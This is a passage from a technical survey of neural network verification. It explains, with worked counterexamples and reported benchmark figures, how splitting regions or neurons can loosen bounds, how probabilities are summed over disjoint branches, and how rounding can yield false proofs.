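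Kern and colleagues saw this behavior in DPNeurifyFV, a verifier that splits the input region and uses symbolic intervals, the pairs of lower and upper linear functions from ReluVal. If an unstable neuron p reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, the calculation may use p's upper function on one path and its lower function on the other, as if p had two values at once. To prevent this, the verifier gives p a fresh variable, carries that variable through the later layers, and substitutes p's stored functions only at the end, after p − p has canceled.

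Each fresh variable also prevents the terms it replaces from cancelling. When Kern and colleagues introduced variables as early as possible in one ACAS Xu network, the output bound first improved and then became much worse. They therefore allow variables for only a fraction λ of the neurons in each layer, and prioritize unstable neurons with wide ranges.

This priority rule can also change its choice after a split. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 3 and y from −1.5 to 1.5. The first layer computes p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(y), and the output is

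ReLU(p + q + 3) − ReLU(p + 3).

Both outer neurons are always active, so the output equals q and its true maximum is 1.5. With λ = ½, the setting in the paper's main experiments, one of the two first-layer neurons gets a variable.

- On the whole region, x has the wider range (4 compared with 3), so p gets the variable and cancels. The upper bound is (y + 1.5)/2, which is at most 1.5.
- The tool's splitting rule favors inputs that have wide ranges and large coefficients in the bounds of unstable neurons. It scores x at 4 and y at 3, so it halves the range of x at 1.
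- On the half with x between −1 and 1, y has the wider range (3 compared with 2), so q gets the variable. Now p does not cancel. Its upper function (x + 1)/2 minus its lower function x leaves (1 − x)/2, which can reach 1, and the bound rises to 2.5.

### Keeping the parent's bound

To keep a split from loosening the bounds, DPNeurifyFV stores the bounds of the region before the split (the parent) and replaces them in each half (a child) only if the new ones are tighter.

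Let U be the parent's upper bound, and let u₁ and u₂ be the newly computed bounds for its two children. Child i receives the smaller of U and uᵢ. U is valid for every input in the parent region, including those in the child, so both bounds are sound for the child, and so is the smaller one. Neither child's bound exceeds U, so the larger of the two doesn't either. The same argument applies at every later split, so the overall bound never loosens during the search.

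The tool also compares the old and new ranges of each neuron inside the network and keeps the tighter bound at each end. This is sound because the true value lies in both ranges. The guarantee that the output bound never gets looser comes from comparing the output bounds. Tightening the neuron ranges would not be enough by itself, because in the example with g, the neuron's range on each half already lies inside its old range and the output bound still gets worse.

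It also applies only when comparing a region with the regions it came from. Let F(x, y) = g(x) + ReLU(y), with x in [−1, 1.4] and y in [−1, 1]. The true minimum of F is 0.

| Cuts | Pieces | Lower bound, recomputed | Lower bound, parent's kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| x at 0.2 | 2 | −1.2 | −1 |
| x at 0.2, then y at 0 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| y at 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting x first makes the bound looser, and the remedy corrects this. But after the second cut, the four pieces still have a looser bound than the two pieces from cutting y alone. The remedy cannot correct this, because the verifier never computed bounds for those two pieces. A poor first cut can therefore still require extra splits later.

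The extra computation is small, since each bound needs one comparison and the verifier makes no additional pass through the network. The main drawback is the extra memory. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so the verifier must store 600 more numbers for every undecided box. At eight bytes per number, 100,000 undecided boxes would need about 480 megabytes more.

Kern and colleagues tested the tool on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a 60-second limit per query. They compared it with nnenum, the best tool on these networks in the 2021 competition, and with ZoPE, whose branch-and-bound code DPNeurifyFV reuses. The times below cover only the queries that each tool solved.

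| Tool | Solved | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 175 | 1,048.2 |
| ZoPE | 176 | 205.9 |
| DPNeurifyFV | 178 | 52.7 |
| DPNeurifyFV without fresh variables | 169 | 1,390.9 |
| DPNeurifyFV without its splitting rule | 177 | 345.8 |

Fresh variables made the largest difference. Every variant reused parent bounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much that reuse contributed.

### What a proof for linear bounds has to assume

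Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, give a stronger guarantee. Their method looks for the inputs on which a property holds. In each region, it uses bound propagation to compute a linear lower bound on a quantity that must be at least 0 for the property to hold, and it certifies every input where this bound is at least 0. Their proposition is that every input certified in a region remains certified after the region is split in two.

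With the range-based rule, g is a counterexample. For the property g ≥ 0, the parent certifies all of [−1, 1.4] because its linear function is the constant 0. After the split, the left child certifies only [−1, 0] because its function is −x, and the right child certifies all of [0.2, 1.4]. The inputs strictly between 0 and 0.2 are therefore no longer certified.

The proof is by induction over the layers. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a child's neuron ranges lie inside the parent's, then the lines around each ReLU are tighter too, and so are the bounds on the next layer. For the step from ranges to lines, they refer to a drawing of the inactive, active and unstable cases. That step is correct for the chord, as the proof for linear programs showed, but whether it is correct for the lower line depends on the slope.

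Suppose a neuron's lower bound has slope α in the parent and α′ in the child. If the neuron is still unstable in the child, its input z can be positive or negative. For the child's line to be no lower than the parent's, α′z ≥ αz must hold for both signs. Positive z requires α′ ≥ α and negative z requires α′ ≤ α, so the slopes must be equal. If the neuron has become active or inactive, the child's line is never lower than the parent's, because z ≥ αz for z ≥ 0 and 0 ≥ αz for z ≤ 0.

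Each neuron must therefore keep the same lower slope while it is unstable. The induction then works for input splits. At any input x in the child, the stored linear functions place z in an interval, which lies inside the parent's interval at x by the induction hypothesis. It also lies inside the child's range for z, where the child's lines run between the parent's lines. The bounds on the neuron's output at x are then at least as tight as the parent's, and weighted sums preserve this.

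A verifier can meet the condition by using one slope everywhere or by copying the parent's slopes to the children. In the example with F, copying the slopes gives a bound of 0 with all four pieces. But fixed slopes can lose precision. For ReLU(y) on [−1, 0.2], an inherited slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −1, while a slope of 0 gives the exact minimum, 0.

The 2023 method instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps in each region, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks their guarantee. The steps are meant to maximize an estimate of the certified volume based on random samples, but a step may fail to improve even that estimate. With exact optimization, the certified volume could not shrink after an input split, because each child region could reuse its parent's slopes. Individual inputs could still drop out of the certified set, because a set without them may have a larger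 volume.

### Splitting a neuron behind unstable layers

Splits on neurons need the further assumption that every neuron in the earlier layers is already stable, which Zhang and colleagues state after their proof. The split neuron's input is then an exact linear function of the network's inputs.

Otherwise, a split can loosen the bound. One example is the network f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.5) on [−1, 1], with all lower slopes kept at 0 so that the slope condition holds. Before any split, the lower line of the outer neuron gives f ≥ 0. If the verifier splits the outer neuron while the inner one is still unstable, f equals ReLU(x) − 0.5 exactly in the active branch. The verifier then replaces ReLU(x) with its lower line, 0, and gets the looser bound f ≥ −0.5.

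The split replaced the outer neuron's relaxation with an exact expression, but it also removed the only place where the verifier used the fact that f is never negative. Before the split, the verifier certifies f ≥ 0 on the whole region, but afterwards it certifies this for none of the inputs in the active branch, which contains the inputs from 0.5 to 1.

Splitting in layer order avoids the problem. If the verifier splits the inner neuron first, the outer neuron's input is exactly x − 0.5 for x ≥ 0, which is at least 0 throughout the active branch. The multipliers in β-CROWN can also avoid it, since subtracting βz from the lower bound z with β = 1 gives 0 again. The search remains complete whatever the splitting order.

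*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of this work, adds such multipliers and reports an average gain in precision of up to 58.6% on a digit classification task. It also describes refinement more cautiously, stating that tighter local bounds "do not guarantee a global improvement in preimage volume", but that splitting typically helps.

### Merged networks that are not nested

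Merging methods have a similar weakness when each refinement chooses its merges from scratch. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the abstract network keeps a share ρ of the neurons, called the reduction rate, and represents the merged ones with intervals in the next layer's biases. A higher ρ gives a larger network, but it may merge different neurons than the smaller one does.

For example, let four neurons each compute ReLU(x) for x in [0, 1], and let the output be

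h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃ − 3h₄,

which is always 0.

| Merged neurons | ρ | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 50% | 1 |
| h₃ | 75% | 3 |
| h₁ | 75% | 1 |
| None | 100% | 0 |

In the first row, the merged neurons contribute at most 1 and the other two cancel. In the second, h₃ contributes up to 3 even when x = 0, where the remaining neurons contribute nothing to offset it. The second network keeps more neurons, yet its bound is three times as large. All four neurons have the same range, so a rule based only on ranges cannot distinguish between them.

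*Explaining, Fast and Slow* therefore forbids new merges during refinement, a restriction that the third row satisfies. This makes the abstractions nested again. For a given input, each neuron that the refinement restores has a single value, which lies in the interval that previously stood for it. If the intervals for all other merged neurons stay the same, the coarser network already allowed every output that the refined one allows.

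This result compares the outputs that the two networks allow. A verifier that bounds those outputs with a changing relaxation can still return a looser bound for the refined network, for the same reason as with g.

The method uses nesting to find small sets of pixels that determine a classifier's decision. Any set that is sufficient for the coarse network is also sufficient for the refined one, so the search can continue from that set after refinement. In tests on handwritten digits with a limit of 100 seconds per image, the sets averaged 204 pixels when the network grew step by step and 409 when the verifier used only the original network. Among runs with a fixed reduction rate ρ, an intermediate network gave smaller sets than the finest one, with averages of 507 pixels at ρ = 10%, 286 at 50% and 373 at 90%. The coarse networks were too imprecise to rule out many pixels, while the fine ones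 took too long to check.

### Splitting neurons in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden neurons' values into the next step, so an error from an early relaxation affects every later step. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reduces this error by splitting the input ranges of unstable hidden neurons at zero. The verifier then recomputes the bounds for all later steps, and it certifies the sequence only if both branches succeed.

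The method chooses neurons by their SHAP attributions, which estimate how much each hidden neuron contributes to the correct class's score. It keeps the highest-ranked fraction and splits those neurons in time order, up to a maximum depth. In an invented example, the lower bound for the correct class is 0.18 and the upper bound for its closest rival is 0.21, so the proof fails. After one split at the first time step, these bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in one branch and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, which proves robustness.

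For an unstable ReLU, Lin and Hong use a lower line with the same slope as the chord, u/(u − l). This slope changes whenever the range does, so the condition from the induction proof fails and a split can loosen the result. Consider a network with two hidden neurons:

Aₜ = ReLU(Aₜ₋₁ + xₜ) and Bₜ = ReLU(Aₜ₋₁ + xₜ + 3), with A₀ = 0.

Let x₁ range from −1 to 1 and x₂ from −1.25 to 0.75, and let the output after two steps be A₂ − B₂/2 + 1.5. With z = A₁ + x₂, the output is ReLU(z) − z/2, which is never negative.

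Before the split, the relaxation puts A₁ between x₁/2 and (x₁ + 1)/2, so z ranges from −1.75 to 1.75. The lower slope is ½, and the output is at least z/2 − z/2 = 0. After A₁ is split, z equals x₂ in the inactive branch and ranges from −1.25 to 0.75, so the lower slope drops to 0.375. The output's lower bound becomes −0.125z, which can be as low as −0.094.

Zero is still the natural place to split a ReLU, but tanh and sigmoid have no corner there, so Lin and Hong treat the choice of their split point as a separate optimization problem. For tanh on [−0.1, 3], the largest vertical gap between the chord and the curve is 0.476. Splitting at 0 leaves a gap of 0.436 on the larger piece, while splitting at 1 leaves about 0.092 on each.

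A search over split points cannot loosen the output bound if it includes "no split" as an option and compares the output bounds that the options produce, because the unsplit bound is always available. Comparing gaps at the neuron does not give this guarantee. In the example with g, halving the region reduced the area of the neuron's relaxation from 1.2 to 0.12 but made the output bound worse.

Lin and Hong tested their method on CIFAR-10 images presented as sequences and on the pen strokes of handwritten digits, using networks with ReLU and tanh activations. It certified more sequences and gave tighter robustness margins than bound propagation without splits, across different network sizes, sequence lengths and perturbation sizes. Its running time grew with sequence length and the depth of splitting.

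## From 2023: adding up verified quantities over disjoint regions

A single violating input makes a property false, even if the network behaves correctly almost everywhere in the region. Some verifiers therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with a quantity, such as the share of the region's volume on which the property holds or the probability that it holds for a random input. They add up results over pieces of the region, so the pieces must not overlap.

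### Verified, refuted and undecided mass

Let X be a random input and p the probability that f(X) ≤ c. The mass of a piece is the probability that X falls in it. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on f for every piece of a partition and sorts the pieces into three groups:

- Verified: the upper bound is at most c, so the property holds on the whole piece.
- Refuted: the lower bound exceeds c, so the property fails on the whole piece.
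- Undecided: neither bound settles the piece.

Let V, F and U be the total masses of the verified, refuted and undecided pieces. They add up to 1. The property holds on all the verified pieces, so p ≥ V, and it fails on all the refuted ones, so p ≤ 1 − F. Together,

V ≤ p ≤ 1 − F = V + U.

The gap between the two bounds is the undecided mass U. When the verifier splits an undecided piece, the masses of the parts add up to the mass of the piece, and each part is verified, refuted or still undecided. V and F therefore cannot fall, and U cannot grow. This holds however the verifier bounds f, even if its bounds can get looser after a split, as long as it keeps the pieces it has already settled.

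For example, let X be uniform on [−1, 1] and let the property be |x| ≤ 0.7, so p = 0.7. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, and its interval bounds are exact on any piece that lies on one side of zero.

| Equal pieces | Verified | Refuted | Undecided | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | [0.5, 1] |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | [0.5, 0.75] |
| 16 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | [0.625, 0.75] |

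If the verifier starts with four pieces and splits only the undecided ones, it reaches the bounds in the last row with eight pieces instead of 16.

The gap also shrinks toward zero in most cases. On a piece whose longest side is w, the interval bounds on f are at most Lw apart, by the earlier Lipschitz argument. If the piece is undecided, c lies between those bounds, so f is within Lw of c everywhere on the piece. Hence

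U ≤ P(|f(X) − c| ≤ Lw),

which approaches P(f(X) = c) as the pieces shrink. This limit is zero unless the output equals the threshold with positive probability.

Bisection can still run forever when checking whether p reaches a given value. In the example, the verifier never proves p ≥ 0.7 because repeated halving gives lower bounds of 0.5, 0.625, 0.6875 and so on. The denominators of these fractions are all powers of two, so none of them equals 0.7.

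### What overlap does to a sum

Overlapping pieces don't invalidate a yes-or-no proof, but adding up their probabilities counts the shared part more than once. Suppose event A has probability 0.03, event B has probability 0.02, and both occur with probability 0.01. The probability that at least one occurs is 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.04, but adding the probabilities of A and B gives 0.05.

Adding the probabilities of A and B, 0.03 and 0.02, counts their overlap twice, so the sum of 0.05 is only an upper bound on the probability of their union. If A and B are two kinds of violation, the verifier can still add their probabilities to conclude that the network is correct with probability at least 0.95. If they are two regions where the verifier has proved the property, the sum overstates what it has proved. Replacing B with "B but not A", as in the disjoint rewriting of properties described earlier,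 gives the correct total, 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04.

Pieces that share only a boundary may look harmless. When X has a continuous distribution, the shared boundary between two boxes has probability zero and doesn't affect the sum. The boundary between two phases of a neuron can have positive probability, however. For X uniform on [−1, 1], consider a hidden neuron with input

z = ReLU(x) − 3ReLU(x − 0.5).

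This input is 0 for every x ≤ 0, positive between 0 and 0.75, and negative above 0.75. The branch z ≥ 0 has mass 0.875 and the branch z ≤ 0 has mass 0.625, a total of 1.5. If the inactive branch requires z < 0 instead, its mass is 0.125 and the total is 1. Reluplex could let its branches overlap at zero, but a verifier that adds up masses needs them to be disjoint.

### Certifying part of a piece

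When pieces are sorted into three groups, a piece counts toward the verified total only if the property holds on all of it. The 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, can also certify part of a piece. The certified parts form an inner approximation of the preimage, the set of inputs on which the property holds.

Bound propagation turns each output inequality in the property into a linear condition on the input. The inputs in a piece that meet all these conditions form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. The polytopes from different pieces are disjoint, so their volumes add up to a lower bound on the volume of the preimage.

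In the example with |x| ≤ 0.7, the relaxation certifies nothing before a split, because the two chords only give f ≤ 1. After a split at 0, f is exactly −x on the left half and x on the right half, so the verifier certifies [−0.7, 0] and [0, 0.7]. These two pieces give the exact answer, whereas the earlier 16 pieces left a gap of 0.125.

A less tidy example is a network that assigns a vehicle's position on a square to one of four parking lots. For the first lot, [0, 1] × [0, 1], bound propagation certifies the points with

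x₂ ≥ 3.79x₁ − 2.65, x₂ ≤ 0.34x₁ + 0.60 and x₂ ≤ 1.99 − 1.11x₁.

These points cover about 60% of the lot before any split.

PREMAP, the longer version that Zhang and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, can also compute an outer approximation by using upper linear functions instead of lower ones. The volume of the outer polytopes is an upper bound on the volume of the preimage, so the inner and outer approximations together bound that volume from both sides.

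The example g(x) = ReLU(x) − x showed that a split can shrink the certified part of a piece. A verifier could prevent this by comparing the new polytope in each half with the part of the old polytope in that half, and keeping the larger. Either choice is valid, and the polytopes it keeps are disjoint because the halves do not overlap.

### How PREMAP splits

PREMAP refines the piece with the largest estimated difference in volume between the preimage and the certified polytope. It estimates both volumes by sampling points uniformly from the piece and counting how many fall in the preimage and how many fall in the polytope.

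For networks with few inputs, it halves the range of one input. To choose which, it tries every input, computes the polytopes for both halves, and picks the input that gives the most volume. Early in the search, the polytopes are often empty for every choice, so comparing volumes doesn't help. The journal version therefore scores how close the sampled points come to meeting the conditions. Its new rules for choosing inputs take 49.7% as long, on average, to reach the same precision.

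For images, PREMAP splits neurons. The usual branching rules favor the neuron that most improves the worst-case bound, which may depend on a single input. Volume depends on all the inputs, so PREMAP picks the neuron whose two phases divide the sampled points most evenly.

A neuron split divides the inputs along the boundary between the neuron's phases, which is usually curved or bent and so cannot be a side of a polytope. PREMAP therefore uses linear bounds on the neuron's input z. A network input certainly belongs to the active branch if the lower bound on z is at least 0, and to the inactive branch if the upper bound is below 0. Polytopes restricted this way are disjoint and sound, but they leave out the inputs for which the bounds don't determine the phase.

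Zhang and colleagues add that any linear function between the two bounds can serve as the dividing plane. This makes the polytopes disjoint but can make them unsound. For example, if f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.5) on [−1, 1], the property f ≤ 0.1 holds exactly when x ≤ 0.6. With a lower slope of 0, the outer neuron's input lies between −0.5 and x/2. The line (x − 1)/4 runs between these bounds and is negative for every x < 1. If the verifier treats the neuron as inactive for all those x, it sets f to 0 there and wrongly certifies x = 0.8, where f is 0.3. For a neuron in the first layer, the two bounds coincide, so this error cannot occur.

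### How PREMAP measures volume

Sampling errors can make a polytope's volume look larger than it is, but they cannot make the polytope unsound, because the linear bounds prove the property on all of it. To prove that the property holds on at least a share p of the region, Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the exact volume once the estimated volume reaches the target. The verifier reports success only if the exact volume also reaches it. They prove this procedure sound for input splits, and both sound and complete for neuron splits in piecewise linear networks. Exact volumes are slow to compute, so the coverage figures in the experiments are estimates.

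For a set of small aircraft collision avoidance networks, an exact method took 6,363 seconds and described the preimage with 131 polytopes. The 2023 method took 11 seconds and covered 91% of the preimage with 12 polytopes. Splitting inputs worked less well on larger input regions. For a network that controls an aircraft joining a formation, 61 polytopes covered 75.4% of the preimage when one velocity input ranged over ±0.2. At ±0.3, 1,002 polytopes covered only 57.6%.

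The paper also tested neuron splitting on a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. The input images could be altered by noise, which could change every pixel by a fraction of its full range, or by a patch, which could change a few pixels arbitrarily.

| Allowed change | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.07 | 247 | 75.2% | 122 |
| Noise, 0.08 | 522 | 75.1% | 306 |
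| Noise, 0.09 | 733 | 16.5% | 507 |
| 4 × 4 patch, center | 678 | 38.2% | 456 |
| 6 × 6 patch, corner | 2 | 100.0% | 9 |
| 7 × 7 patch, corner | 7 | 84.2% | 10 |

The position of a patch mattered more than its size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect the output more and so leave more neurons unstable.

At a noise level of 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, whereas the preimage method reported 100.0% coverage after three seconds. This estimate means that the method found no uncovered points in its sample. A few violating inputs could still exist, so the estimate doesn't prove the image robust.

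### PREMAP2

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends PREMAP to convolutional networks, which have far more unstable neurons. The extended version, PREMAP2, tightens the bounds on other neurons after each split. It propagates the split constraint back to earlier layers with the formula that Zhou and colleagues use for relaxed clipping, then recomputes the bounds of later layers.

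PREMAP2 also replaces the rule for choosing which neurons to split. Björklund and colleagues tried random combinations of ten scores and found that dividing the samples evenly was associated with slower progress. The four scores in the best combination all measure how loose a neuron's relaxation is. The most heavily weighted score averages this looseness over the sampled points where the neuron's input is negative.

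The original PREMAP needed even splits partly because it drew all its samples at the start. After ten even splits, each piece has only about ten of the original 10,000 samples, too few for a reliable estimate. PREMAP2 draws new samples when a piece has too few. If random points from the whole region rarely land in the piece, PREMAP2 starts from a point inside a polytope that encloses the piece, moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the polytope, and repeats. It then discards any points outside the piece.

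Users can give each input a weight, so that the result is a probability under a non-uniform distribution instead of a share of volume. Uneven weights make the estimate less reliable. Björklund and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If 10 of 1,000 samples have weight 1 and the others have weight 0, the effective sample size is 10.

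PREMAP2 also reports confidence intervals, computed by redrawing the samples with replacement many times and measuring how much the resulting volumes vary. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. They can be misleading when the certified share is near 100%. If all 2,000 samples fall in the certified region, every redrawn set does too, and the interval has zero width. This would happen in about one run in twenty even if 0.15% of the region were uncertified.

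On control tasks, PREMAP2 was at least ten times as fast as PREMAP. For patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on small color images, it finished three times as many non-trivial cases within ten minutes.

### Adding up probabilities over neuron branches

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses branch and bound to check whether P(f(X) > 0) is at least a threshold η. Earlier probabilistic verifiers either did not split or split the input region. BaB-prob splits neurons, with z ≥ 0 in the active branch and z < 0 in the inactive one, so its branches are disjoint.

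For each branch, BaB-prob bounds the probability that X lies in the branch and f(X) > 0. It uses bound propagation to compute linear lower and upper bounds on f and on each split neuron's input.

- The lower bound is the probability that the lower function of f is positive, the lower function of every active neuron is at least 0, and the upper function of every inactive neuron is negative.
- The upper bound swaps lower and upper functions throughout.

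The proof that these bounds are sound goes layer by layer. An input that meets the stricter conditions in the first layer has the required phases there. The linear functions for the second layer are therefore valid at that input, so it has the required phases there too, and so on up to f. The same argument shows that every input in the branch with f > 0 meets the looser conditions.

BaB-prob adds up the lower bounds over all branches and, separately, the upper bounds. It returns "true" once the total lower bound reaches η and "false" once the total upper bound falls below η. Until then, it splits the branch with the largest gap between its bounds. The table shows the running example, with f(x) = 0.7 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), X uniform on [−1, 1], lower slopes of 0, and neuron ranges that stay fixed after a split.

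| Branches | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 1 |
| First neuron active | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| First neuron inactive | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total after one split | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Total after splitting both neurons | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last row is exact because no neuron needs a relaxation. A network has finitely many neurons, so the two totals eventually become equal, which makes the method complete as well as sound. It also decides the case p = η, where bisection may run forever.

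Individual splits can make the totals worse, for the reason given in the section on looser bounds. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.5) + 0.1 is always positive. Before any split, the relaxation proves this, so the total lower bound is 1. If the verifier splits the outer neuron first, that neuron's input lies between −0.5 and x/2. No value of x is certain to be in the active branch, and only x < 0 is certain to be in the inactive one, so the total lower bound drops to 0.5.

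Kern and colleagues solved a similar problem by passing the parent's bound on to each child, but that does not work for probabilities. If the parent's mass is at least 1, each child's mass may still be less than 1. The parent's lower bound applies only to the sum of the two children's masses, so the verifier would have to store it for the pair.

BaB-prob tries to avoid such splits by choosing neurons with a low uncertainty level, which Wang and Tsiotras define as the probability that a neuron's lower function is negative while its upper function is at least 0. In the example, the outer neuron has an uncertainty level of 0.5 and the inner one has 0. One version, BaB-prob-ordered, splits neurons layer by layer, so the neurons it splits always have a level of 0. The other, BaB+BaBSR-prob, splits the first neuron in order of BaBSR score that has a level of at most 0.01.

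### Comparison with earlier probabilistic verifiers

Wang and Tsiotras compared both versions with PROVEN, a 2019 method that uses linear bounds without splitting, and PV, a branch-and-bound method by Boetius and colleagues that splits the input region. They added Gaussian noise to an input, cut off the outermost 0.3% of the noise, and set η to 0.95. The table gives the share of problems each method settled within two minutes.

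| Problems | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | Ordered | With BaBSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 16 channels | 3,072 | 17% | 0% | 37% | 70% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Linearized networks | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
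| Control tasks | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

Splitting neurons was much better for images, and splitting the input region was better for ACAS Xu. The control tasks show that the number of inputs isn't the only factor. The ordered version of BaB-prob did better on fully connected networks, and the version with BaBSR did better on convolutional networks, where it sometimes needed a hundredth as many splits. A fourth method, based on semidefinite programs, ran out of time or memory on nearly everything beyond toy networks.

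The image tests are easier than full robustness, because each one checks the right class against a single randomly chosen rival.

The soundness proof also assumes exact probabilities. If the inputs are independent, the mass of a box is easy to compute as a product of one-dimensional probabilities. The mass of a neuron branch is the probability of a polytope, which is much harder to compute in high dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate each polytope's probability from 100,000 random samples, so the answers in their experiments are statistical. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems solved.

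The confidence depends on how far the estimated total is from η. Under the paper's formula, the estimate for a single branch must exceed 0.95 by about 0.003 to reach 99.99% confidence, while a total spread over thousands of small branches must exceed it by about 0.013. The formula covers only a single check, but BaB-prob checks after every split and stops at the first success. Repeated checks make a wrong answer from sampling error more likely.

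When the answer is only statistical, running the network directly on random inputs becomes a serious alternative. Wang and Tsiotras use such sampling as the ground truth for their toy networks, where PV and both versions of BaB-prob gave the right answer on all 60 problems. The main advantage of branch and bound over sampling is that its answer can be certain, but only if the branch probabilities are exact.

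### Paths through a text generator

A language model generates text one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens so far. Each run produces one sequence, so different complete sequences are disjoint events. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability that the output satisfies a property is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that satisfy it.

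Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use this to bound the probability that a model's output satisfies a requirement. They build a tree of possible outputs for a given prompt. They follow every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and send the remaining probability to a "low probability" sink, where exploration stops. A path also goes to this sink if its total probability falls below 0.01%. Paths longer than 20 steps go to a "truncated" sink, and paths that break the output format go to an "invalid" sink. The model checker PRISM then adds up the probabilities.

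The bounds are derived as they are for regions of inputs. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.29 and something rarer with probability 0.01. After A, the output satisfies the requirement with probability 0.9, and after B it never does. The explored paths that satisfy the requirement total 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the low-probability sink holds 0.01. The true probability of satisfying the requirement is therefore between 0.63 and 0.64.

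In general, the upper bound adds the low-probability and truncated mass to the lower bound. It leaves out the invalid mass, because no continuation can repair a broken format.

At each step, the method refines the tree by expanding the five most probable cut-off branches. Their probability moves to complete sequences or to less probable cut-off branches, so the gap cannot grow.

### Results and limits for text generators

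The main test used a small GPT-2 model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. There are 7,840 possible parts, and Spieker and colleagues tested versions trained on 1% to 70% of them. For versions trained on at least 15%, the most likely plan was correct for every test part. But with 15% of the data, the explored valid plans had a total probability of only 0.907 on average, and the remaining 0.093 went to the low-probability sink. With 70%, these figures were 0.974 and 0.026. The sink may contain valid plans, so the model trained on 70% produces a valid plan with an average probability between 0.974 and 1.

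Five rounds of refinement reduced the median sink mass from 0.090 to 0.067 for the 15% model, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% model. The weaker model spreads its probability over so many unlikely plans that expanding a few makes little difference.

Spieker and colleagues also counted the parts for which the model puts the manufacturing steps in a permitted order with probability at least 0.9. They used the lower bound on each part's probability, so the true count is at least as high as the one they report. The reported count rose from 25.2% of the test parts with 10% of the data to 97.1% with 30%.

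A lower bound gives less information about violations. With 10% of the data, the method found no plan with steps in the wrong order, but the low-probability sink held an average probability of 0.155, some of which could belong to such plans. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that finding no violation does not prove there is none.

The second test used a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings of characters. An outside program checked whether each complete string described a chemically possible molecule. For the 90 prompts where the method found at least one valid molecule, the total probability of complete strings averaged 0.248, and that of valid molecules averaged 0.084. About two thirds of the explored probability belonged to impossible molecules. The true share of valid molecules could be very different, because about three quarters of the total probability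 ended in the sinks.

Spieker and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the limit of 20 steps. However, truncated paths held only 0.018 of the probability on average over all 200 prompts, so most of the missing probability must be in the other sinks.

The 0.0001 cutoff limits the size of the tree. Different beginnings of the same length are disjoint events, so at most 10,000 of them can each have a probability of at least 0.0001. Over 20 steps, this allows at most 200,000 beginnings. The largest tree in the molecule test had 37,397 states, and the average prompt took about nine minutes.

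The same cutoff rules out long texts. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most likely path falls below 0.0001 after 88 tokens. The method then finds no complete sequence longer than that, and a requirement that only longer texts can satisfy gets a lower bound of 0. Lowering the cutoff would raise this length limit only somewhat, because the number of paths needed to capture a fixed share of the probability can grow exponentially with length.

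## 2020 to 2026: checking and comparing refined proofs

A verifier can give a wrong answer even when the theorem behind its refinement is correct, because the program may contain bugs and because the theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, while computers round. The annual competition VNN-COMP has exposed some of these errors since 2020 by running many verifiers on the same problems. Since 2022, some verifiers have also produced certificates, records of a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

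### Rounding error

A small network shows how rounding alone can produce a false proof. Let

N(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, N(x) = x. But 32-bit arithmetic has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so a computer with standard rounding gets N(x) = 0 for every x in the region.

Suppose the property is N ≤ 0.5. A verifier that computes interval bounds with ordinary 32-bit rounding gets an upper bound of 0 and wrongly reports that the property holds, because the exact output at x = 1 is 1. If the verifier instead rounds upper bounds up, as ReluVal does, it gets 2, which is sound but too loose to prove anything.

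Conversely, an exact proof can be wrong about the network as it runs. On [0.9, 1], an exact proof shows that N ≥ 0.9, yet the network outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, acknowledge that verifiers currently assume an ideal mathematical implementation of the network. Certificates can correct the verifier's rounding errors, but they don't cover rounding in the network itself.

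### Certificates for split problems

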